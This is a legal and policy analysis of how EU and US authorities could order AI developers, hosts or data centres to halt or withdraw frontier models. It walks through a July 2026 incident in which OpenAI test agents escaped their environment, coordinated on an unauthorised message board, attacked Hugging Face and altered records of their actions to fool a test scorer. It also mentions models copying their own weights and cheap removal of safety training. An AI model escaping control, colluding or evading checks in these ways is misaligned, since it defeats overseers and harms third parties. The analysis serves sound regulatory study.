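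If the model's weights were poorly protected, the Commission could evaluate the model and ask the provider to move the weights to a safer site. The provider might then take its work out of the data centre, but the Commission would not have ordered the data centre to do anything. The guidelines also require the provider to report serious security breaches of the infrastructure as incidents, including cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the provider's control. The Commission should therefore hear about a breach, even though it cannot switch anything off.

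The implementing regulation comes closer to reaching data centres. Article 2(2) lets the European Commission request access to the hosting infrastructure, including to "inspect and modify the system state" while testers interact with the model. But the access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, and CMS likewise describes it as a means of making evaluations thorough. Testers who used it to shut the model down would exceed that purpose.

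A cloud company that refused to let the testers in would not itself breach the regulation. But the model provider must make sure that no technical or other constraint seriously obstructs the evaluation, so it would have to persuade the cloud company to let them in or risk a fine. A provider can reduce that risk by writing the Commission's access into its hosting contract.

Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020, the general market surveillance law, lets authorities enter premises that a company uses for its business, which might include a rented data hall, to find breaches and collect evidence. The AI Act applies this regulation only to AI systems, so an inspector might use the power to investigate ChatGPT, which is a system, but could not use it to investigate only GPT-5, which is a model.

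The same article contains product law's closest equivalent to an order against a third party. If nothing else can remove a serious risk, an authority can require a company to take down online content about a product. If the company refuses, the authority can require online service companies to restrict access to the website or app through which people reach the product. Such a restriction could cut off users in the EU, but the model would keep running in the data centre and answering requests from elsewhere.

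### Whether the host can be a target

Article 93 applies only to providers, and hosting a model does not by itself make a company a provider. The guidelines give the example of a developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository and remains the provider. The same reasoning should apply to a cloud company that rents machines to OpenAI, since it neither develops GPT-5 nor offers it under its own name.

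A cloud company can become a provider if it does more than host models. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all develop their own models, and the Commission can address them about those models. A cloud company that retrained a customer's model heavily enough would also become the provider of the modified version, though its duties would cover only the modification.

A cloud company could also become the provider of a model it did not train. If an American developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence, and a cloud company then builds the model into an assistant and sells it in the EU, the cloud company counts as the model's provider under the guidelines. The Commission could then ask the cloud company to withdraw the model.

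For AI systems, the Act also binds distributors, meaning companies that make someone else's system available in the EU. Authorities could order an online marketplace to stop selling a finished AI product. Renting out the machines the product runs on is unlikely to make a company a distributor.

The Digital Services Act may offer an indirect way to get a model removed from public repositories. The AI Act leaves that law's liability rules for online intermediaries in place. Under those rules, a host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but it can lose this protection if it learns of the content and fails to act quickly. If a provider refused to withdraw an open model, the Commission could notify the repository that the files were being offered in breach of EU law. Whether a model's weights count as illegal content under these rules is untested. The repository might remove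 them to avoid the risk of liability, but copies that people had already downloaded would remain.

### Other EU laws on data centres

The NIS2 directive (Directive 2022/2555), the EU's main cybersecurity law, binds cloud and data centre companies directly. National authorities enforce it, normally those of the country where the company has its main EU base. They can inspect sites, give binding instructions on preventing or dealing with an incident, and order a company to end a breach. If a large operator still does not comply, they can in some cases have a certificate or authorisation for its services suspended.

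The NIS2 directive protects networks against attacks and failures, and a dangerous model does not in itself breach it. But if an AI agent running in a Dutch data centre broke out of its customer's account and into the operator's own systems, the authority could instruct the operator to isolate the affected machines, which would also stop the agent. The authority would have weaker grounds if the operator's network were sound and the agent attacked only outside organisations. NIS2 also does not treat a company's in-house data centre as a data centre service, so a developer that trained a model in its own data centre might avoid this part of the directive.

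The GDPR also lets data protection authorities ban cloud companies, as well as their customers, from processing personal data. Cloud companies normally act as "processors", which handle personal data on a customer's behalf. An authority that found a training run unlawful could order the cloud company to stop working on the personal data involved. Training data collected from the web almost always includes personal data, so the order could halt the run. The authority would need to find a breach of data protection law, and the developer could try again after removing the data or justifying its use.

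The Commission announced its planned Cloud and AI Development Act in April 2025 as part of a plan to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by making permits easier to get. The act had not become law by December 2026. A bill to encourage construction is not an obvious place for a shutdown power, though the Parliament or the member states could try to add one during negotiations.

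National criminal law may be the fastest way to stop particular machines. In May 2024, police forces working through Europol took down or disrupted more than 100 servers that criminals used to spread malicious software. Police could use similar powers if an AI agent were attacking hospitals from a rented server. They would need evidence of a crime and any warrant national law required, and they would normally seize or disconnect the machines involved rather than close the data centre.

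### Three cases

If a company is training a new, unreleased model in a data centre in Finland, the Commission cannot order the company or the data centre to stop. It can expect a notification if the run will exceed 10^25 FLOP, and it can try to negotiate a pause. If the company is instead continuing to train a model already on the EU market, the Commission can arguably request a pause, but only after an evaluation.

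The Commission also could not stop the same company from training the new model in Texas, because the AI Act applies based on where the company supplies the model, regardless of where it trains it. The Commission could ask the company to keep the finished model off the EU market, but the company could go on training it and selling it elsewhere. Finnish authorities would have no local data centre to inspect, so they could not use the cybersecurity and criminal-law routes without help from American authorities.

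The third company serves a released model from a data centre in Frankfurt. The Commission can ask the model's provider to stop serving customers in the EU, and it can fine the provider for refusing. It cannot give that order to the cloud company unless the cloud company is itself the provider. A provider that complied could probably keep using the same machines to serve customers in Brazil, because that is not supply on the EU market. The exception would be a Brazilian customer that built the model into a product and sold the product in the EU.

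## Whether a withdrawal order would be issued and obeyed

The Commission's legal position is strongest against a released model that its provider sells in the EU. But no public record by early December 2026 shows that the Commission has requested a restriction, withdrawal, recall or any other measure under Article 93. In its first four months with these powers, it sent questions, received incident reports and took advice. A provider with customers and money in Europe would probably obey a withdrawal request, but could only partly carry it out if it had published the model's weights.

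### The first four months

Accounts differ on when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq gives 29 August 2026, a Saturday. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives Monday 24 August, which is more likely. Mätzler is a partner at Prighter, a firm that represents model providers in the EU, so he has dealt with the Office directly.

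The requests required one group of companies to explain how they secure their models, use outside experts to test them, and monitor them after release. According to Constantin, the Office also asked whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. The other group, which had not published summaries of their training content, had to supply those summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright law.

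In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen put the first group at about 10 companies and the second at about 20, which roughly fits Cornelißen's total of more than 30. Mondaq gives more than 30 for the copyright group alone, but may have applied the total to one group. Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

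The Office titled the documents "Simple request for information", but the Commission can fine a model provider that ignores one. Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* that every company had replied by November.

The Act does not oblige providers of very capable models to use outside testers, though she also said it does. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and a recital allows the testing to be internal or external. A provider could therefore dispute a measure imposed solely because it had done all its testing in-house, particularly if it had not signed the code of practice.

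OpenAI's incident reporting has also caused friction. On 5 September, the company confirmed that its agents had used DseWiki, a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission told Reuters that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and Cornelißen relays a report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. The Commission could fine OpenAI if it filed late, but has not announced a case.

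According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model before the Commission could demand it. ENISA's tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in September therefore seem to have resulted more from cooperation than from the new powers.

In October, Virkkunen said that the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control, the Arabic-language news site Arab48 reported. She told a conference in Dublin that the Commission would "stand ready to take all necessary steps", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Some lawyers think the research exemption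 excludes them.

A month later, Virkkunen admitted that although OpenAI and Anthropic had filed reports, the Commission still lacked a full picture of the incidents. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had happened, which models caused them, which took place in Europe and what the companies had changed since.

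The Commission is unlikely to order an early withdrawal while it cannot tell which model caused which incident. Article 93 requires a measure to be "necessary and appropriate", and the Commission would struggle to show that withdrawing a particular model was necessary without that information. It could act on a single well-documented attack, but the provider would then argue that a narrower measure was enough.

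*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists no further step against the two companies by 24 November. It describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to make sure that the Commission follows up its questions with evaluations and, if needed, "market removal and fines".

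When the ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, the Commission again began by asking questions. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. It did so under the Digital Services Act because it was questioning them as operators of app stores, a search engine and social networks.

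### The people who would prepare a case

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff on the eve of enforcement. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, and that most of the unit had technical backgrounds. The counts of 36 and over 40 probably describe the same team at different times.

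A team of that size can read 10 sets of answers about safety, but it would struggle to test several leading models at once, especially if they are becoming harder to evaluate, as Virkkunen says. In the open letter that Uuk describes, the signatories complain that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about training computation and test results.

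Outside experts can fill some of the gap. Verdict reports that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has become the Office's lead scientific adviser. He is also one of the scientific panel's 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms and mostly work in universities, according to the European Commission. The panel can start the process of asking a provider for information if a third of its members, or 20 people, agree. The Commission called the panel to a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the monitoring of models and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission has not announced any qualified alert since.

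Testers who are both experienced and independent may be hard to find, because private organisations that test leading models often do so by arrangement with the developers. The Commission must consider such contracts before it appoints an expert.

The Commission does not legally need an evaluation to request a withdrawal, so a small staff would not rule out a request. But its lawyers would have to justify the request within days if the provider asked a court to suspend it. Ordinary investigations take far longer. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened an investigation into Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertising only on 3 December 2026, according to *Meta faces fines* (2026). A fine for defying a withdrawal request should be quicker, because refusal is easier to prove than a failure to manage risk, but it could still take months.

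### Washington's objections and Europe's dependence

The companies most likely to receive a withdrawal request are American, and the US government has fought EU digital rules for years. In August 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital laws he considered unfair to American companies. That December, the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Weeks later, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed that law, from entering the United States.

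The Commission has kept enforcing its rules against American companies since then, as the Meta case and the December requests show. In those cases, the companies risked losing money and having to change some of their practices, but their products stayed available. Withdrawing a leading American model would be a much larger step, and Washington could present it as a trade barrier.

The reason for the withdrawal would probably affect how Washington reacted. The Trump administration itself stopped a model on security grounds in June, so it would find it awkward to object in principle to the EU doing the same. It could more easily object to a withdrawal over missing copyright documents. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that Virkkunen argued at a summit that the United States is moving towards similar protections through its courts and state laws,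 while the US government argued the opposite there. Brussels hopes that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will make a global agreement on AI easier, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

European users' dependence on American models may restrain the Commission more than any threat from Washington. A bank or hospital that has built its software on one model cannot always replace that model in a week, and it would complain to European politicians. Virkkunen says the most important task is to develop European models faster so that the EU does not depend on American and Chinese ones. While that dependence lasts, the Commission has good reason to choose a narrow restriction over a withdrawal. Cornelißen advises project managers to treat losing a model in the EU as a separate risk, with a low probability but a high impact for products that rely on agents.

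### Companies based outside the EU

Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission's powers also cover foreign companies. The legal authority to order a company in California or Beijing to act does not guarantee that the Commission can make it comply.

The authorised representative required by Article 54 gives the Commission a contact in the EU. The representative keeps the technical documentation for 10 years, answers the AI Office's questions and can receive its requests in place of the provider. It may be a specialist firm, such as Prighter, that has no control over the model.

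The representative cannot withdraw the model, and Article 101 allows fines only against providers, so the Commission could not fine the representative for a provider's refusal. But the representative must resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, and must tell the AI Office why. A provider that defied the Commission could therefore lose its representative, and would need a new one before it could lawfully release its next model in the EU.

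A Commission fine is directly enforceable in every member state. If the company does not pay, national courts and bailiffs can collect the debt by their ordinary methods, including freezing its bank accounts and seizing money its European customers owe it. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years to collect from the date the fine becomes final. Each attempt to collect restarts the five years, and the period is paused while the company has been given time to pay or a court has suspended payment.

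These measures work poorly against a company with no assets or operations in the EU, because American courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign penalties. For example, France's data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company without an EU office, €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting French people's photographs. The next year, the authority added €5.2 million in daily penalties because the company had not shown that it had complied. The AI Act's rules on models would not allow the Commission to add daily penalties.

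OpenAI and Anthropic are in a different position because they have European offices and many paying business customers, who might leave a supplier that openly defied the law. The fine alone might not persuade them to comply. If a provider with a turnover of €20 billion made a fifth of its sales in the EU, the maximum fine of €600 million would equal about eight weeks of those sales, so a company that cared only about revenue might prefer to pay and keep selling.

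The evidence so far suggests that the large companies would obey. Anthropic obeyed the American order in June although it disagreed with the reasons. On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for stricter rules and cited their own decisions to pause the testing and release of some models (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). A company that has paused a model voluntarily has less reason to fight a request to do the same. But a voluntary pause is weak evidence of how a company would respond if it believed the Commission was wrong.

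Other companies have resisted much smaller demands. According to the law firm Sorainen, the Commission's preliminary view is that Temu, an online marketplace founded by a Chinese company, failed to answer several requests for information in a foreign subsidies case. Inspectors could visit Temu's office in Ireland, but the Commission has no matching power to inspect a model provider's premises.

### Blocking users in the EU

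A provider that accepted a withdrawal would normally block access from the EU and keep serving everyone else. It can refuse connections from EU internet addresses, close accounts with EU billing details and stop signing EU customers. OpenAI blocked access from Italy in 2023. The June order, by contrast, led to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic had to exclude people by nationality, which is much harder to check than location.

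Some users would bypass the block. A virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country, can make a user in Madrid appear to be in New York. An employee in Paris could use an account that the company's American parent opened and paid for.

Whether the provider would be to blame depends on what counts as supplying the EU market. The EU's general rules on product sales treat an online offer as made in the EU if the seller targets users there. A provider that had blocked European addresses and refused European customers could argue that it no longer targeted EU users, even if a few got through. Its case would be weaker if it noticed thousands of accounts registered as American connecting from Germany every working day and did nothing.

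Corporate accounts are a more serious problem than individual VPN users because one contract can cover thousands of employees. The Commission could deal with this in its request, for example by asking the provider to base the block on where people use the model as well as on the customer's address. The provider would also have to get cloud companies that resell its model to apply the same rule.

### Models that anyone can download

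A regional block works only while the provider runs the model itself. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its licence for the versions that process images excluded people and companies based in the EU, but Meta could not stop them from getting the files from somebody else.

In early 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network, where anyone could copy them. Meta tried to take the weights back by sending removal notices to websites, but the model stayed in circulation.

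The law can also prevent a provider from taking back permission to use its model. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable. OpenAI could delete the files from its pages and end support, but a company that had already downloaded them would still have OpenAI's permission to use them. EU law could override that permission, but the Commission would need power over the user, and Article 93 gives it power only over the provider.

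A recall would therefore do little more than stop new supply, and what an authority could do about each copy depends on who holds it:

| Where the model is | What an EU authority could do |
|---|---|
| The provider's own website or API | Request a withdrawal under Article 93 |
| A public repository | Ask the provider to delete its files, and notify the repository of other copies |
| A cloud company's service | Use Article 93 only if the cloud company counts as the model's provider |
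| A product built on the model | Order the maker to correct or withdraw the product if it breaks the rules for AI systems |
| A private person's computer | Nothing under the rules on models |

The size of the model makes a large practical difference to enforcement. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with published weights, has about a trillion parameters, and at one byte each it would need at least 13 H100 chips just to hold them. Most people can use a model of that size only through a hosting company, and there are few enough of these for an authority to find them.

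The Commission would still need a legal route to those hosts. After a withdrawal, it could argue that anyone who keeps building the model into EU products becomes its provider. The Commission's guidelines apply that rule when a developer has kept its model out of the EU from the start, so the argument is untested for a model withdrawn later.

The Commission can do more about future releases than about copies already published. It could ask the provider not to publish the weights of an improved version from the same training run. Older copies would keep running but gradually fall behind newer models. For a model that helped people make weapons, this would do little to reduce the risk, because an old copy would remain as dangerous as it was on the day of the recall.

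### When a modifier becomes the provider

People who download a model often modify it, usually by fine-tuning (training it a little further on new examples). Under the Commission's guidelines, they become the modified model's provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If they do not know the original's training computation and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

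Few modifications use close to a third of 10^25 FLOP, which would keep 1,000 H100 chips busy for almost four months at a third of their theoretical speed. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200.

The threshold makes sense for documentation duties, since it spares a small firm that has taught a model legal vocabulary from documenting work it did not do. But it is a poor guide to danger, because someone who stripped the safeguards from a powerful model and posted the result online would normally not be its provider, so the Commission could not ask that person to withdraw it. National authorities would also have few powers to use, because model weights alone are not an AI system.

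The Commission could turn to the original developer, but it would have to show that the developer had done something wrong or that its own release still created the risk. Article 55 may help because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess the risks that come from a model's release, and people will foreseeably remove the safeguards from a model they can download. The Commission could therefore fine a developer that had ignored that risk and ask it to stop supplying the weights, though neither step would retrieve the modified copy.

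## One incident under each set of rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. One of the two models behind the agents had not been released. The Commission's enforcement powers began about three weeks later, and neither American bill had become law. If the rules had been in force that month, officials could have stopped very different parts of OpenAI's work under each set.

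### What happened in July

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's investigation. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI found evidence implicating its own agents on 20 July. It publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

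At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found no effect on other customers' models or datasets, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services.

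The released model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, led the attack. OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse hacking tasks because the test was meant to measure how well they could hack. It had also missed warning signs for weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

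OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype and closed it to its researchers. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. After that, smaller training runs and tests continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* dates the restart of that run to 28 August. These pauses affected training and research, not the supply of models to customers.

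No order could have stopped the attack, which peaked a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 16 July the public knew that something had broken into Hugging Face, but officials would not have known where to send an order, whatever their powers. They could only have influenced what OpenAI did from about 21 July, including whether it ran the same kind of test again.

### The ordinary EU procedure

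The Commission would probably have begun with a request for information, as it did in reality. On 31 July, officials said that OpenAI had briefed them before the incident became public and that they might follow up more formally (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a complaint from the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, that Europe's response "has been silence".

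OpenAI could have argued that the AI Act did not cover the test, because the Act excludes research and testing before a model's release. A Commission official said the Act can apply when a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market, according to a Euronews report relayed by Hardwareluxx, but experts disagree. The exclusion does not protect testing in real-world conditions, but this exception may not help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI had not planned to test anything on Hugging Face's servers.

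The Commission's position is much stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the exclusion ends once a model is on the market. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. The most likely example would be an attack by an unreleased model alone. The Commission could act against the prototype only if it came from the same large pre-training run as a released model, and OpenAI's disclosure doesn't include the prototype's training history.

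The Commission would not have needed to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol before requesting its withdrawal from the EU. If it had announced its intention on 21 July and allowed the normal 10 working days, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to respond. But the withdrawal would have been hard to justify as "necessary and appropriate", because the version that customers use has safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test. Withdrawing that version would not have made OpenAI's test environment safer.

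A mitigation measure would have suited the problem better. The Commission could have asked OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 Sol out of hacking tests until outside experts had checked the test environment. The Commission would first have had to consult the AI Board and evaluate the model, which would probably have taken longer than OpenAI's own two-week pause. It could also have cited OpenAI's promise, made by signing the Code of Practice, to continue developing and using a model only while the risks were acceptable.

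### EU interim measures

The Commission could in theory have issued an interim order much sooner, as early as 21 July. It would have needed an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence that OpenAI appeared to have broken the Act. OpenAI's failure to notice the attack for days suggests a breach of its duty to manage systemic risk, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI didn't publish much of the best evidence until its technical report of 26 August, so on 21 July the Commission would have had to rely on the company's short first account.

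OpenAI would have replied that the matter was no longer urgent because it had shut down the prototype and tightened its controls. That would have been a good answer if the Commission could check it. A regulator with only the company's word might reasonably have ordered a stop and lifted it after an inspection.

The regulation does not limit interim measures to keeping a model off the market, so the Commission could have tried to order a halt to hacking tests that used GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an order is the only EU measure that might have stopped internal testing within days. It is also the easiest to challenge in court, since OpenAI could dispute both the Commission's authority to create the power and the Act's application to the test.

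### The export-control order

The US Commerce Department could have sent OpenAI a letter like the one Anthropic received in June. Anthropic switched off its two models for everyone because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. OpenAI would probably have had the same problem, so customers everywhere could have lost GPT-5.6 Sol within hours.

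The same letter would have done little to stop OpenAI from repeating the test. An order limited to foreign nationals would have barred the company's foreign staff from the prototype, but its American engineers could have run the evaluation again. The department would have needed a wider order to stop them, and export-control law is a poor basis for restricting what Americans do with a model inside the United States.

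The department would have had a slightly better legal case than in June, because these models had broken into a real company, whereas the known evidence against Anthropic's models concerned minor software flaws. But applying the law's reference to weapons of mass destruction would still have been a stretch.

### The Kill Switch bill

The Secretary of Homeland Security could have issued an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The intrusion fits the bill's definition of lost control well, because the agents pursued a goal OpenAI had not intended and ignored the limits it had set. It fits the definition of concealment less clearly. METR and Redwood Research found that agents altered records of their own actions, but mainly to fool the test's automatic scorer, and the scorer may not count as a "monitoring or shutdown mechanism".

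The US House of Representatives bill may not cover this incident, because it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and this one began in a structured test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out of that environment. OpenAI could answer that the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require such testing to be controlled.

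The government has the better argument because Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test. The bill might not cover this intrusion, although its sponsors cited it in support.

OpenAI would almost certainly have been a covered entity because of its commercial models. The bill lets the Secretary act on any covered technology "of such covered entity", which should include the prototype if its training cost enough, even though it earned nothing and had no outside users. An order could have required OpenAI to shut down the prototype, GPT-5.6 Sol or both, everywhere.

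The bill does not mention training. An order to stop inference would make reinforcement learning hard to continue, because the model has to produce answers before the developer can reward them. It would probably not cover the first stage of training a new model. The order would also have had to be proportionate, and a worldwide shutdown of GPT-5.6 Sol seems unlikely to have met that requirement once OpenAI had closed the prototype.

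OpenAI would also have had to report the incident by 4 August, 15 days after becoming aware of it. It did so two weeks earlier, although the law did not require it to.

### The FRONTIER bill

Only the FRONTIER bill expressly covers all of OpenAI's work relevant to the incident. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could have stopped the prototype's training and tests, as well as public access to GPT-5.6 Sol, with a single order.

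A finding of imminent catastrophic risk would have been much harder to justify. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the intrusion under California, New York and Illinois laws that require developers to report certain incidents. They doubted that it demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk", since it caused limited financial harm and no physical injury. If the incident might not require a report under those laws, a halt would be hard to justify under a bill that also requires the danger to be present or impending.

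The government could have argued that agents able to break into Hugging Face could also break into a hospital, and that OpenAI had shown it might not notice for a week. That is a serious argument about the prototype while it was running. Once OpenAI deactivated the prototype, the Secretary would have had to show that the company was about to use it again, or that GPT-5.6 Sol posed the same danger on its own.

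If the Secretary had served a provisional order on 21 July, it could have lasted until 4 September, a week after OpenAI restarted its largest training run. A final order issued on 4 September would have expired on 3 December unless the Secretary renewed it.

The bill would at least have given officials more information. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, developers must report incidents including loss of control, and large developers must report catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

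### An order to the data centre

No pending American bill clearly gives officials this power. If Congress had passed something like the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, an official could have ordered the company running the data centre to cut off the machines that OpenAI was using for the test. That would have stopped the agents whether or not OpenAI cooperated. It would also have stopped any training or service to customers on the same machines, but not a copy of the model running elsewhere.

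Only this kind of order could have worked without OpenAI's help during the attack, but the operator would probably have noticed the attack no sooner than OpenAI did. Hugging Face saw the attack from the receiving end, but someone would still have had to trace it to a particular building.

### The six orders compared

The table assumes that each power had existed on 21 July and that officials had used it against OpenAI:

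| | EU ordinary procedure | EU interim measure | Export-control order | Kill Switch bill | FRONTIER bill | Facility order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Measure is "necessary and appropriate"; evaluation needed for mitigation | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | Security concern, with no published finding | Loss of control or another listed incident, outside structured testing | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | An emergency, as the law defines it |
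| Target | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, affiliates and anyone knowingly helping | Data centre operator |
| What stops | Supply of GPT-5.6 Sol; tests of it only after an evaluation | Supply of GPT-5.6 Sol; perhaps tests of it | Foreign nationals' access; in practice, all public supply | Use of either model, in public or in-house | Training, testing and supply of either model | All work on the chosen machines |
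| Territory | EU for supply | EU for supply | Worldwide | Worldwide | Worldwide | One site |
| Duration | No fixed limit | None stated | No fixed limit; 18 days in June | None stated | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Depends on the law |
| Penalty for refusal | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same, if a fine is available at all | Fines, and prison for wilful breach | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and prison for wilful breach | Depends on the law; falls on the operator |
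| Court review | EU courts; the measure stays in force unless they suspend it | EU courts, on the same terms | Very limited | Federal appeals court, within 60 days | Federal district court, after a final order | Depends on the law |

The export-control order would have been the quickest measure and the most disruptive to customers, but OpenAI's American engineers would still have had the prototype. The FRONTIER bill had the most suitable measure, but on the public facts the Secretary probably could not have met the legal test for using it. The Kill Switch bill comes closest to giving officials a power they could both have justified and used against the prototype, if a court accepted that the incident had gone beyond testing.

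### The fines in numbers

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum EU fine of 3% would be €600 million. If the euro and the dollar are treated as equal, penalties under the Kill Switch bill would reach that amount after 30 days at the top rate. Penalties under the FRONTIER bill, at $10 million a day for a single violation, would reach it after 60 days.

For a larger company with a turnover of €400 billion, roughly that of Google's parent company, Alphabet, the EU maximum is €12 billion. The Kill Switch penalty would take 600 days, or about 20 months, to reach that amount, and the FRONTIER penalty would take 1,200 days, or more than three years. Each extra €1 billion of turnover adds a day and a half to the first period and three days to the second.

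This happens because the EU maximum rises with a company's turnover and the American daily rates do not. A $20 million penalty is more than a third of an average day's turnover for the smaller company (about €55 million) but less than 2% for the larger one (about €1.1 billion).

The FRONTIER penalty also stops growing when the order ends. A company that defied a provisional order and one final order for the full 135 days would owe up to $1.35 billion for a single violation. That equals the maximum EU fine for a company with a turnover of €45 billion. A company with a higher turnover would risk more money by defying the Commission. Several violations would raise the American total.

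Fines may still be smaller than the cost of obeying. If the €20 billion company earned all its revenue from one model, a worldwide shutdown would cost it about €55 million a day, nearly three times the Kill Switch penalty. Under the American bills, Homeland Security could also refer a company to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for an order. Under the US House of Representatives FRONTIER bill, wilful defiance could bring prison as well as a criminal fine of up to $1 million.

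Similarly, Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders under the EU rules to outnumber large fines in the first year, and thinks that having to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a single penalty (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

OpenAI might have faced no fine for ignoring an order in the July incident, because it had already shut down the prototype. The Commission could still have fined it for the original failure to manage the risk of GPT-5.6 Sol. The American bills' highest penalties apply only to a company that disobeys an order.

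### If the weights were already public

If OpenAI had published the weights of both models before July, its own response would have been the first measure to fail. Deactivating and encrypting its copy of the prototype would have achieved little when thousands of other people had copies.

The Commission would have had a stronger legal position if OpenAI had published the weights as part of its business. The prototype would then have been on the EU market, and the exclusion for research before release would no longer have applied. The Commission could have evaluated the prototype, requested its withdrawal or ordered an interim measure. OpenAI could not have claimed that the urgency had passed, because the model would still have been available to anyone who wanted to repeat the attack.

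An EU order would have had a much smaller effect, because OpenAI could have complied by deleting its own files. The Commission would then have had to contact repositories, possibly including Hugging Face, which could have been hosting the model that attacked it.

An export-control order would have been close to useless, because US export rules generally don't cover software and technology that a company has already published, and foreign nationals would have had their own copies by then.

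Under the Kill Switch bill, OpenAI would still have had to shut down its own service. Homeland Security might also have been able to send orders to other companies that hosted the model, but only those that earned at least $500 million a year from it. A developer that only offered a download might not be covered, because the bill applies to companies that supply a model through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism".

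An order under the FRONTIER bill could still have halted OpenAI's own training and tests, but not other people's work with the published files. The Secretary would have found it easier to show that the danger continued, and could perhaps have kept renewing an order that did little to reduce it.

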